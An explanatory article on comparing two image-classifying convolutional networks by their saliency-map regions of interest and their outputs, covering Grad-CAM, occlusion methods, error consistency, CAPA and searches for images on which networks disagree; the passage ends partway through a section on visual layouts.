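# Comparing two convolutional networks by their regions of interest and their outputs

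## What does it mean to compare two networks by where they look and what they answer?

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a list of scores, one for each class it can identify. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Comparing two such networks by their regions of interest and their outputs means giving both the same image, then recording each network's answer and the region of the image that its score for that answer depends on. The answer comes directly from the network, but finding the region requires a second procedure, called an explanation method, and there are many of these.

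*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) compares which parts of a photograph of a hot-air balloon mattered in three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The sky around the balloon seemed to matter more in AlexNet, a fairly simple network from 2012, than in the other two. In the deeper VGG network, the basket mattered far more than anything else in the picture. VGG's second-highest-ranked class was "parachute", and the researchers presumed that the network had learned to tell balloons from parachutes by the square basket.

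With two networks and one image, there are four possible cases.

| | Same region | Different region |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | The networks may be using the same evidence, though they could still respond to different things in it, such as texture and outline. | The image probably holds more than one usable cue. The agreement may fail on an image that has only one of them. |
| Different answer | The difference probably lies in what each network makes of that part, or in how it ranks similar classes. | The different regions may explain the different answers, or may only accompany them. |

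These are hypotheses, and each needs its own test. If AlexNet and VGG both answer "balloon", the photograph belongs in the top right cell. *VAC-CNN* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which presents a tool for comparing up to 13 networks, gives half of an example for the bottom left cell. The network ResNet-152 mistook one flamingo for a crane, although the highlighted region was correctly on the bird. To complete the example, a second network would need to have the same region and give the right answer.

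Accuracy, the share of test images that a network gets right, cannot separate the four cases. Two networks that are each 80% accurate may fail on the same images or on entirely different ones. Accuracy also doesn't show where in an image a network looks. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a VGG network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search. It did well on further pictures from the same search, but its accuracy was only 82% on test images from elsewhere. The highlighted regions lay on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so a gender stereotype was enough to score well. Accuracy on the search pictures alone would have given little warning of this. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping its size the same, a retrained network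 reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

### What a convolutional network computes

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the results. In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fong (2020) gives the example of a single row, 1, 6, 5, 4, 1, and the filter −1, 0, 1. At the first position the sum is −1 + 0 + 5 = 4, and the next two positions give −2 and −4. The result is positive where the values rise from left to right and negative where they fall, so this filter detects edges. A step called ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves 4, 0, 0.

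The grid of results from one filter is called a feature map, and it shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. The next layer's filters run over these feature maps, and pooling layers in between shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. The patterns become more complex in deeper layers. Zintgraf and colleagues found one feature map halfway through a network called GoogLeNet that responded mostly to the eyes of animals, and another that responded mostly to backgrounds. The maps also become coarser. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, they measure 14 by 14 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels.

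The final layers combine the feature maps into one score $y^c$ for each class $c$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p^c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_j e^{y^j}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the second score rises to 2, the first class drops to 47% although its own score is unchanged. An explanation method can work on either the score or the probability. Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two on a picture of an elephant for which AlexNet's three leading classes were all kinds of elephant. Before softmax, the three maps looked much alike, since the same features support every kind of elephant. After softmax, the maps differed and showed that AlexNet used the ears to tell the three classes apart.

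AlexNet has about 61 million weights, which are set automatically by training. Training starts from random values, runs a random batch of labelled images through the network and measures the error with a formula called the loss. It then computes the gradient, which is how much, and in which direction, the loss would change if each weight moved very slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats the process with another batch. A trained model consists of the design of its layers and the final weights, so two models with the same design can differ if they started from different random values or learned from different images. Comparing what two models do is more practical than comparing their weights because, as Fong points out, there are far too many weights for anyone to understand a model by reading them.

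### How Grad-CAM makes a saliency map

A saliency map is a grid of numbers over an image that shows how much each place mattered to a network's score for one class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes an early method, which takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels to measure how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Maps of this kind are fine-grained but tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) instead uses the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to parts of objects and still keep the layout of the image. Grad-CAM remains standard teaching, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) gives it its own section.

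The method has three steps. Write $A^k$ for feature map number $k$, and $A^k_{ij}$ for its value in row $i$ and column $j$. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, which is the gradient of the class score (before softmax) averaged over the $Z$ cells of the map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and keeps only the positive part:

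$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Last, it enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image, filling in the values between cells by interpolation.

Two tiny feature maps are enough to follow the arithmetic. Let the class be "cat", and let the maps be

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the gradients of the cat score over the four cells of $A^1$ are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5, so $\alpha_1 = 0.5$. Over $A^2$ they are −0.9, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.1, which gives $\alpha_2 = -0.5$: more of whatever the second filter detects would lower the cat score. The weighted sum is

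$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.5\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1.5 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and ReLU turns the −2 into 0. The map for "cat" lies on the left half of the image, most strongly at the top.

Grad-CAM keeps only the positive part because the map should show evidence for the class. Selvaraju and colleagues report that without this step, the maps sometimes spread to other classes and located objects less well. Averaging the gradients is harder to justify. An older method, class activation mapping, applies only to networks that average each feature map and feed the averages into a single final layer. In those networks the class score is a weighted sum of these averages, and Grad-CAM produces the same map as the older method. In a network with more layers after the feature maps, the averaged gradient is a linear approximation to a nonlinear function, and it can mislead. In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and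 colleagues (2019) compared three feature maps from one image. The map covering the head had the largest Grad-CAM weight, yet showing the network only that part of the image raised the class score least.

### Hiding parts of the image

The other family of explanation methods needs no gradients, at least in its simplest form. That form slides a grey square across the image, runs the network on each altered copy, and records how far the class score falls. Places where the score falls far get high values in the map. This is closer to an experiment than Grad-CAM is, because it measures how the score changes when part of the image is hidden. It is also slower. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, while the more careful hiding method of Zintgraf and colleagues took 20 minutes per image on AlexNet and 70 on VGG, on the hardware of the time.

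A network has no input that means "nothing here", so when part of an image is removed, the gap has to be filled from a substitute, called the baseline image. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) uses a completely grey or heavily blurred image for which the network has very low confidence in the class. *COSE* (2023), a study of how consistent saliency methods are, uses a black image for a related method. None of these is neutral. A grey square in the middle of a photograph is itself unusual, so the score may fall because of the square as well as because of what it covers. Zintgraf and colleagues filled the gap with pixel values that fit the surroundings, so their maps give little weight to any patch that can be predicted from its neighbours.

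Two later methods refine the idea. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and uses it as a mask over the image. It then weights the map by how much higher the class score is for the masked image than for the baseline image. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes iGOS++, which adjusts a mask step by step so that the class score drops when the marked pixels are hidden and stays high when only those pixels are shown.

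### From a map to a region of interest

A saliency map has a value at every point in the image, so the region of interest depends on a chosen threshold and consists of the points where the saliency is above it. Selvaraju and colleagues used a threshold of 15% of the map's maximum when they drew boxes around objects. In the tool of Xuan and colleagues, users choose the threshold, for example 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

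The choice of threshold can decide which cell of the table an image falls in. Dividing the cat map above by its largest value gives 1 and 0.75 in the left-hand cells. A second network might produce 1 and 0.3 in the same cells, and zero on the right. At a threshold of 0.15, both networks have the same region, the left half of the image. At 0.5, the second network keeps only the upper left quarter, so the regions differ, even though neither network has changed and no measure of overlap has been applied yet.

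Rescaling each map by its own maximum also removes information about the strength of the evidence, so a class that the network all but rules out can have a map as bright as the top class's. For one picture of a dog and a cat, VGG-16 gave 49.6% for "bull mastiff" and 0.2% for "tiger cat", but Score-CAM still produced a clear map for each, on the right animal. Showing the probabilities next to the maps restores the missing information. Each map also depends on the class, as well as the network and the image. When two networks answer differently, a flamingo map from one and a crane map from the other may differ simply because the classes do. Drawing maps of both classes for both networks avoids this confusion.

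It is unwise to read a large region as a sign of a good network, because two comparisons found opposite patterns. In a demonstration by Xuan and colleagues, seven networks classified photographs of crayfish against cluttered backgrounds. AlexNet, which was right on 14% of that class, had a very small region, while ResNet-152, the most accurate of the seven on crayfish, had one of the largest. Xuan and colleagues concluded that networks with broader regions suit cluttered pictures, but they based this on looking through the images of one class. *Boosted W/Z Tagging with Jet Charge and Deep Learning* (2019) compares two networks that classify images of particle jets, using gradients with respect to the pixels, and there the better network concentrated on much smaller regions. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the tasks and the explanation methods differ.

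"Where the network looks" is shorthand for the places in an image that the network's score for a class depends on, according to a particular explanation method. Selvaraju and colleagues write of "where the model has to look to make the particular decision", but a convolutional network's filters pass over every pixel. The qualification about the method is needed because there is no correct map to check against. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 places and the class has one score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a problem with so many unknowns and one known quantity has infinitely many solutions.

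For example, iGOS++ and Grad-CAM were both applied to a network trained on more than 10,000 images to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. iGOS++ sometimes highlighted characters printed on the image, while Grad-CAM, which uses a coarser grid, highlighted only the chest area. Anyone who used iGOS++ for one network and Grad-CAM for another could therefore find a difference this large between two identical networks. A comparison has to use the same explanation method for both networks, and even then, different maps may not mean that the networks differ.

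## On which images do the two networks disagree, and how can more such images be found?

The doubts about saliency maps do not affect a comparison of answers, which also picks out the images for which a map is worth making. The basic record is a count of how many test images both networks classify correctly, how many only one of them does, and how many neither does. Take two networks, A and B, that are right on 76% and 80% of the same 1,000 images:

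| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 705 | 55 | 760 |
| A wrong | 95 | 145 | 240 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Accuracy measures only how many images each network gets right. B's lead of four percentage points is the net result of 95 images that only B gets right and 55 that only A gets right. Those 150 images are a natural place to start investigating why the networks decide differently.

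The 145 images that both networks get wrong need to be split further, by whether the two wrong answers match. If A labels a picture of a flamingo "crane" and B labels it "spoonbill", the networks disagree, but the image falls in the same cell of the table as a flamingo that both label "crane".

Disagreeing on the answer is also different from differing in confidence, which is the probability a network gives to its answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) illustrates this with two classes. If one model gives them probabilities of 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models give different answers although their outputs are almost the same. If one model gives 99% and 1% and another gives 51% and 49%, their answers match although their outputs are far apart.

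Two networks can differ in confidence merely because their scores are on different scales. Doubling all of a network's scores would leave its answers unchanged but raise the 67% in the earlier softmax example to 87%. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore calibrated each model before comparing it with others. They scaled and shifted its scores by the same amounts for every class, which changes the model's confidence but not its top class.

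### Error consistency

A and B are both right or both wrong on 850 of the 1,000 images, but two accurate networks would often agree in this way even if their errors were independent. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters, to whether each answer is right or wrong.

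If the errors were independent, both networks would be right on a share $p_A p_B$ of the images and both wrong on a share $(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the accuracies. The expected agreement is the sum of the two:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = 0.76 \times 0.80 + 0.24 \times 0.20 = 0.656$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.85. Kappa divides the excess over chance by the largest excess there could be:

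$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} = \frac{0.85 - 0.656}{1 - 0.656} \approx 0.56$$

Kappa is about 0 when the networks' errors are independent, 1 when the networks are right and wrong on exactly the same images, and negative when each tends to succeed where the other fails. It cannot reach 1 if the networks differ in accuracy. B is right on at least 40 images that A gets wrong, so their agreement cannot exceed 0.96 and their kappa cannot exceed 0.88.

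When both networks are nearly perfect, a single shared error can change kappa a lot. If each network gets 10 of 1,000 images wrong, kappa is 0.49 when they share five of those errors and 0.39 when they share four. For A and B, one more or one fewer shared error changes kappa by less than 0.01. Geirhos and colleagues advise using images on which accuracy is neither perfect nor at chance level. They also simulated pairs of independent observers to see how far kappa differs from zero by chance, because Cohen's original formula for the margin of error turned out to be wrong.

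This is one reason most of their test images were unusual. They used line drawings, black silhouettes, and "cue conflict" images, in which a computer transferred the texture of one object to the shape of another. Ten people saw each of these images for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. Sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images, and the researchers averaged the probabilities of the 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories.

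In all three experiments, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another. The highest kappa, 0.793, was for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which come from different design families and have 121 and 18 layers. Pairs from the same family scored higher on average, but pairs from different families also scored high. Networks were far less consistent with people. On the cue conflict images, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person.

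Geirhos and colleagues conclude that all the networks they studied seem to use fairly similar strategies, but the accuracies suggest a narrower reading. On the cue conflict images, ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. Only the shape counted as the correct answer, and each network was right on 18% of the images. Together, these figures imply that both networks were wrong on about 78% of the images. Most of their agreement was therefore a shared failure to answer by shape, which a common reliance on texture would produce. In a further test, networks that answered by shape more often also made errors more like people's. Kappa with people rose from 0.066 for a network with a shape bias of 20.5% to 0.195 for one with a bias of 81.4%.

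All of these networks date from 2012 to 2019. Goel and colleagues cite a 2021 follow-up in which models trained on more data had begun to make mistakes more like people's.

A high kappa is necessary for a shared strategy but does not prove one. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of the sorting programs Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same list by different steps. Two networks can likewise give matching outputs while relying on different regions.

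### Counting the wrong answers and the probabilities

Goel and colleagues criticise error consistency on two grounds. If two models are wrong on the same question, this counts as agreement even when their wrong answers differ, and the probabilities behind the answers play no part. Their own measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), keeps the form of kappa but redefines both of its ingredients. The observed agreement becomes the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions in the set $D$:

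$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_i p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i)$$

Here $p_1(o_i)$ and $p_2(o_i)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $i$ of question $x$. For the expected agreement, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. An independent model is assumed to spread the rest evenly over the wrong options, so with $n$ options per question,

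$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

CAPA was built for language models and multiple-choice questions, though Goel and colleagues also extend it to classification. The multiple-choice formula is enough to compare A and B if each image is treated as a question with 1,000 options and each network's answer is given a probability of 1. The expected agreement drops from 0.656 to 0.608, because two independent networks would almost never pick the same wrong class out of 999. CAPA then depends on the 145 images that both networks get wrong. It is 0.62 if they give the same wrong answer on all of them and 0.25 if they never do, while error consistency is 0.56 either way.

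The assumption that errors are spread evenly fits image classes poorly. Networks are far more likely to mistake a flamingo for a crane than for a toaster, so two networks may give the same wrong answer because the classes look alike rather than because the networks are similar.

In the two-class examples, using probabilities also gives nearly identical outputs slightly lower observed agreement than very different ones. The agreement is 0.500 for the first pair (49% and 51% against 51% and 49%) and 0.510 for the second (99% and 1% against 51% and 49%). CAPA no longer treats the first pair as complete disagreement and the second as complete agreement, but it hardly separates them. Comparing the probabilities directly is a better way to find images on which two networks differ in confidence.

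### Three networks on 2,000 images

A simpler way to count disagreements is to check only whether the networks give the same answer, regardless of whether it is correct. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) ran pretrained versions of VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet50 on 2,000 images, two for each category of Synthetic ImageNet-1K.

| Pair | Same answer | Different answer | Share with the same answer |
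|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 and VGG19 | 1,464 | 536 | 73.2% |
| VGG16 and ResNet50 | 1,178 | 822 | 58.9% |
| VGG19 and ResNet50 | 1,194 | 806 | 59.7% |

The two VGG networks, which have nearly the same design, agree most often. The three counts also imply that all three networks agree on at least 918 images and at most 1,178. Nyiri and Gibaru take the counts as support for another test, in which they give one network the pixels that are most important for another.

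A kappa cannot be computed from these counts alone, because it also requires each network's accuracy on these images. Nyiri and Gibaru assume an accuracy of about 90% for the VGG networks, based on published results for ImageNet. That figure cannot be right here if accuracy refers to the top answer. Two networks that were each right on 90% of the 2,000 images would both be right on at least 80%, and so would give the same answer on at least 1,600. VGG16 and VGG19 match on only 1,464.

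The comparison also lacks a control pair of networks with the same design and training data that differ only in chance factors, such as their random starting weights. If two such VGG16 networks also agreed on about 1,464 images, there would be no reason to attribute the 536 disagreements between VGG16 and VGG19 to the difference in design.

### Choosing images from a large pool

An ordinary test set may contain few images on which two good networks disagree, and labelling a much larger one is expensive. Running the networks on unlabelled images is cheap. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, use this in what they call a maximum discrepancy competition: they run all the networks on a large unlabelled pool $\mathcal{D}$ and ask people to label only the images on which two networks differ most. For networks $i$ and $j$, the best image is

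$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\; d_w\big(f_i(x), f_j(x)\big)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the answer of network $i$ and $d_w$ is a distance between the two answers. The distance comes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. It adds up the weights of the steps on the shortest path between two classes, and steps near the top of the hierarchy weigh more. "Fountain" and "church" are 0.0859 apart, while two water birds, "drake" and "American coot", are only 0.0037 apart. Without these weights, a confusion between two similar birds could count for as much as one between a dog and a watermelon.

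The pool held 168,000 photographs from Flickr, gathered for 200 of the ImageNet classes. Wang and colleagues compared eleven convolutional networks, which form 55 pairs. For each pair, they took the 30 images on which the two networks disagreed most, or 1,650 in all. They kept an image only if both networks were at least 80% confident, since a low-confidence mistake is less informative about how a network decides. Five graduate students then judged whether each image contained what the first network predicted, and whether it contained what the second predicted.

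Exactly one network was right on 53.5% of the images where the networks disagreed. Both were right on 32.9%, which can happen when a photograph contains two objects, such as guacamole and a mortar. On the other 13.6%, they gave different wrong answers. Images chosen only for their difficulty would separate the networks less well, because both networks can make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues report that VGG16 and ResNet34 give the same wrong answer on 3,149 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, a collection of images that tend to mislead classifiers.

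The selected images also suggested reasons for the disagreements. Of the two most accurate networks, a ResNeXt pretrained on Instagram pictures tended to name objects in the foreground, while EfficientNet-B7 more often named objects in the background. Some networks inferred an absent object from its usual surroundings, confidently answering "snorkel" for an underwater scene or "toaster" for toasted bread. These explanations are hypotheses based only on the images and the networks' answers. Saliency maps could help test them, for instance by showing whether EfficientNet-B7's region of interest lies in the background.

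The WordNet distance has a drawback for comparing regions, because it favours answers that are far apart in meaning and therefore photographs with two unrelated objects, where different regions are expected. It passes over disagreements between similar classes, such as flamingo and crane, where both networks may well rely on the same bird. Studying those cases would require a different distance or no distance at all.

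### Synthesising images that two models classify differently

A pool can only yield images that someone has already taken. Golan and colleagues make new ones, which they call controversial stimuli. Choose two models, A and B, and two classes, $a$ and $b$. The aim is an image in which model A detects $a$ but not $b$, while model B detects $b$ but not $a$. The score of an image is

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(a),\; 1-p_A(b),\; p_B(b),\; 1-p_B(a)\,\}$$

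The models here give each class a separate probability, without softmax, so a model can detect two classes in an image or none. The score is the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only when all four are high. Suppose model A gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and "3" a probability of 0.1, while model B gives "3" a probability of 0.8 and "7" a probability of 0.3. The four numbers are then 0.9, 0.9 (1 − 0.1), 0.8 and 0.7 (1 − 0.3). The score is 0.7, below the minimum of 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required.

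The search starts from random noise and changes the image in small steps, using the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed. The search doesn't require knowing the correct label in advance. Because the two models disagree about the finished image, at least one of them must differ from human judgment, whatever people see in it.

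The first experiment compared nine models of handwritten digits, some of which were not convolutional networks. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 synthetic images and 100 ordinary ones. When both models in a pair had only learned to map images to labels, the synthetic images usually looked meaningless to people, although the two models confidently detected different digits, such as a 7 and a 3. A small VGG network still detected digits in such images after extra training on pictures without digits.

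When one of the two models classified by how well it could reproduce the image as each digit, the synthetic image was almost always a recognisable digit, and people agreed with that model. One such model, Analysis by Synthesis, predicted the human ratings best over the whole set.

The second experiment compared seven models on small photographs in ten classes, with 60 people. The best predictor of human judgments was a hybrid that had learned both to classify images and to tell likely images from unlikely ones. A Wide-ResNet with the same layer design, trained only to classify, did significantly worse. Their difference in performance therefore points to how they were trained and used. No model in either experiment predicted a person's judgments as well as the average judgment of the other people did.

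### Steering an image generator

Regions of interest are hard to compare on images that look like noise, because these images have no basket or beak for a saliency map to mark. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) keeps the search among realistic images by using Stable Diffusion, a program that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. With a suitable denoising procedure, the starting noise and the encoded text fully determine the image. Gradients can then pass from the classifiers back through the whole process, so the search can adjust the noise and the encoded text instead of the pixels.

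For a class $y$ and two classifiers $f$ and $g$, the search maximises

$$p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the generated image. The first prompt asks for a photograph of the class. This objective concerns confidence in one class and does not require different answers. A difference of 0.5 could come from probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45, and both classifiers might then still answer $y$.

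Augustin and colleagues compared three pairs of networks. The first was a pair of vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. One had standard training and the other had adversarial training, which makes a network resist small changes designed to mislead it. Images that raised the confidence of the adversarially trained network and lowered that of the standard one kept the object's shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The standard network gave the class a confidence of zero for these images. This supports earlier findings that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape.

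The next pair was ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with the text of each class name. CLIP classified waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". For "space bar", the search produced an image of those words against outer space. CLIP appears to respond to parts of the class name, so the two models seem to have learned different meanings for the same class. Comparing the regions of interest might not reveal this difference, since both models could rely on the spoon.

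ConvNeXt-B also differed from the vision transformer ViT-B on empty wine glasses, which ConvNeXt-B classified as "goblet" and ViT-B as "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both labels as wrong. Such an image would be easy to miss in an ordinary test set because it shows nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

### Whether extreme images represent ordinary behaviour

All three methods search for the largest disagreement, so none of them measures how often two networks disagree. For each pair, the competition selected 30 of 168,000 images. Exactly one network was right on 53.5% of the selected images, but that figure can't be used to estimate the share in the whole pool.

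Some evidence suggests that performance on extreme images still reflects ordinary performance. Wang and colleagues ranked their eleven networks by their results on the selected images, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking by ImageNet accuracy. The same two networks took the top two places in both rankings, though in opposite order. But PNASNet-5-Large fell from third by accuracy to seventh on the selected images, and VGG16, with an accuracy of 73.4%, ranked above ResNet101, with 77.4%. These shifts could mean that the selected images expose weaknesses that the standard test set misses, or that doing well on them depends on something that matters little for most photographs. Wang and colleagues recommend using the competition alongside accuracy, not in place of it.

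The evidence from controversial stimuli is less reassuring, because a ranking based mainly on synthetic images would have been wrong for ordinary ones. Analysis by Synthesis predicted human judgments best over the whole set of digit images, but models trained only to classify did better on the ordinary digits. On ordinary small photographs, the best predictor was a VGG-16 network rather than the hybrid.

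Golan and colleagues nevertheless argue that ordinary images are not enough. They imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones while professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. On ordinary photographs, this network could be as accurate as one that looks at the animals. Only an unusual image, such as a phone picture of a wild animal, would reveal the difference. This is a good argument for using extreme images to learn what a network can respond to. It doesn't show that the same cue decides most everyday cases, where several cues may be present.

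Augustin and colleagues then searched LAION-5B, a collection of images from the web, for real pictures like the ones they had generated. They used descriptions such as "a spoon on a wooden table", and CLIP made the same errors on the real pictures. The errors were therefore not artefacts of the image generator. How common they are remains unknown, because the researchers searched for the situations they expected to cause errors.

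Measuring how common a disagreement is requires a two-by-two count on a random sample of ordinary images. For A and B, exactly one network is right on 150 of the 1,000 images. If a cue found in extreme images explains why the two networks differ in ordinary use, changing or hiding that cue should change the answers on many of those 150.

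## How are two regions of interest set side by side and measured?

For each of the 150 images that only A or only B gets right, the regions of interest are compared using one map from each network. Apart from the network itself, everything that shapes a map has to be the same for both, so that any difference between the maps comes from the networks.

### Keeping everything except the network the same

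Both networks need the same picture, cropped the same way, because published networks often come with their own routines for cropping and resizing. If one routine cuts off the edges, an object near the edge can't appear in that network's map.

Both maps also have to come from the same explanation method. Birchfield illustrates this with two networks that have a known difference. One was trained on ordinary images, and the other on images with a marker in one corner that offered a shortcut to the answer. The marker-trained network was right on 98% of test images with the marker and 63% of those without it. On marked images, the highest point of its map was in that corner 96% of the time with pixel gradients and 100% of the time with Grad-CAM. The ordinary network's highest point was rarely there, so either method would have exposed the difference. On unmarked images, the marker-trained network's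 highest point was in the corner 56% of the time with pixel gradients and 92% of the time with Grad-CAM, so the same network appears much more dependent on the corner with Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM also requires a choice of layer, and the usual choice, the last convolutional layer, is not equivalent in every design. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) lists the receptive field for each layer of AlexNet and VGG-16, which is the square region of the image that can influence one cell. In the last convolutional layer of both networks, neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, but the receptive field is 151 pixels wide in AlexNet and 196 in VGG-16. Three layers earlier in VGG-16, the cells are 8 pixels apart and the receptive field is 92 pixels wide, so a map from that layer would be finer. The last convolutional layers are the closest match between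 the two networks, but their maps can still differ because their receptive fields differ in size.

Methods that hide parts of the image don't require choosing a layer, but they have other settings, such as patch size. Zintgraf and colleagues found that hiding larger patches makes a map smoother and eventually blurred, so the patch size should be the same for both networks.

The maps then need a common scale. Dividing each map by its maximum gives the brightest cells the same value, while dividing it by its sum makes its cells add up to 1. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares the maps of several network designs with records of where people look, notes that this conversion determines which properties of a map survive the comparison. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) converted the predictions of six models of human gaze into several kinds of map, each suited to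 a different measure. On one measure, for which lower is better, the best model scored 0.39 with the most suitable kind of map and 1.13 with the least suitable, which was worse than the 0.70 that the weakest model scored with its most suitable map.

There are also two ways to set the threshold. A fixed value, such as 0.5, lets the regions differ in size, while keeping the same number of pixels from each map makes them equal. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) blurs each map and keeps its brightest pixels, as many as the main object occupies. Regions of equal size make it easier to check whether two networks rely on different places, but they can't show that one network relies on more of the image than the other.

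### One class for both networks, or each network's own answer

When two networks predict different classes, a map of each network's predicted class helps to explain its prediction. The maps can instead show the same class for both networks, to compare which parts of the image count towards that class in each.

In *Beyond saliency*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2017) mapped the region of interest for each network's own prediction on a photograph of a red bus parked in front of buildings. VGG-16 correctly classified the photograph as "coach", and its map lay on the bus. AlexNet classified it as "cinema", and its map covered parts of the bus and the buildings. Li and colleagues infer that AlexNet treated the bus as the marquee above a cinema entrance.

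This is plausible, but the maps may differ only because they are for different classes, as with the flamingo and the crane. It would help to also map "coach" for AlexNet and "cinema" for VGG-16. If AlexNet's "coach" map lay only on the bus, AlexNet could separate the bus from the buildings, and its error would come from how it ranks the two classes. If the map also spread over the buildings, the networks would differ in what they use as evidence for a coach. Another option is to map the "coach" score minus the "cinema" score, which shows which parts of the image favour one answer over the other.

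Li and colleagues show nine pictures of this kind, all of which AlexNet got wrong and VGG-16 got right. They conclude that VGG-16 is more accurate because it separates objects better. The comparison would need pictures that both networks get right to show whether AlexNet's regions spread in general or only when its answer is wrong.

Li and colleagues also pass their maps through a filter modelled on human attention, which favours whole objects over scattered pixels. In a picture of a grand piano, the filter removed many points outside the piano that AlexNet's unfiltered map had marked. They consider this an improvement, but if AlexNet did use those points, the filter would hide a real difference between AlexNet and another network.

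Comparing two networks on a common class is complicated when a network rejects that class. Zintgraf and colleagues mapped the correct class for 34 randomly chosen images, including some that the network got wrong, and coloured evidence for the class red and evidence against it blue. Grad-CAM discards the evidence against a class, so its map for a rejected class omits evidence that may have led the network to reject it.

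Sometimes the two networks have no class in common to map. Li and colleagues also compared VGG-16 with VGG-Face, which has the same 16-layer design but was trained on 2.6 million face images. In a photograph of a girl holding a puppy, VGG-Face's map highlighted the girl's face, while VGG-16's map highlighted the puppy's face and its output was "Labrador retriever". The difference in classes is enough to explain why the regions differ.

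### Side by side, overlaid or subtracted

Suppose two networks produce the following maps for the same image and class, on a common scale from 0 to 1:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.1 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

At a threshold of 0.5, A's region of interest is the top half of the image and B's is the left half. A figure can place the maps side by side, lay one over the other, or show the difference between them. *Comparative Layouts Revisited* (L'Yi, Jo and Seo, 2020) reviewed 127 papers that use such layouts for charts and diagrams of all kinds. Of the 245 examples in the review, 106 were side by side, 39 were overlaid and 38 showed the relationship directly. Most of the others combined several layouts.

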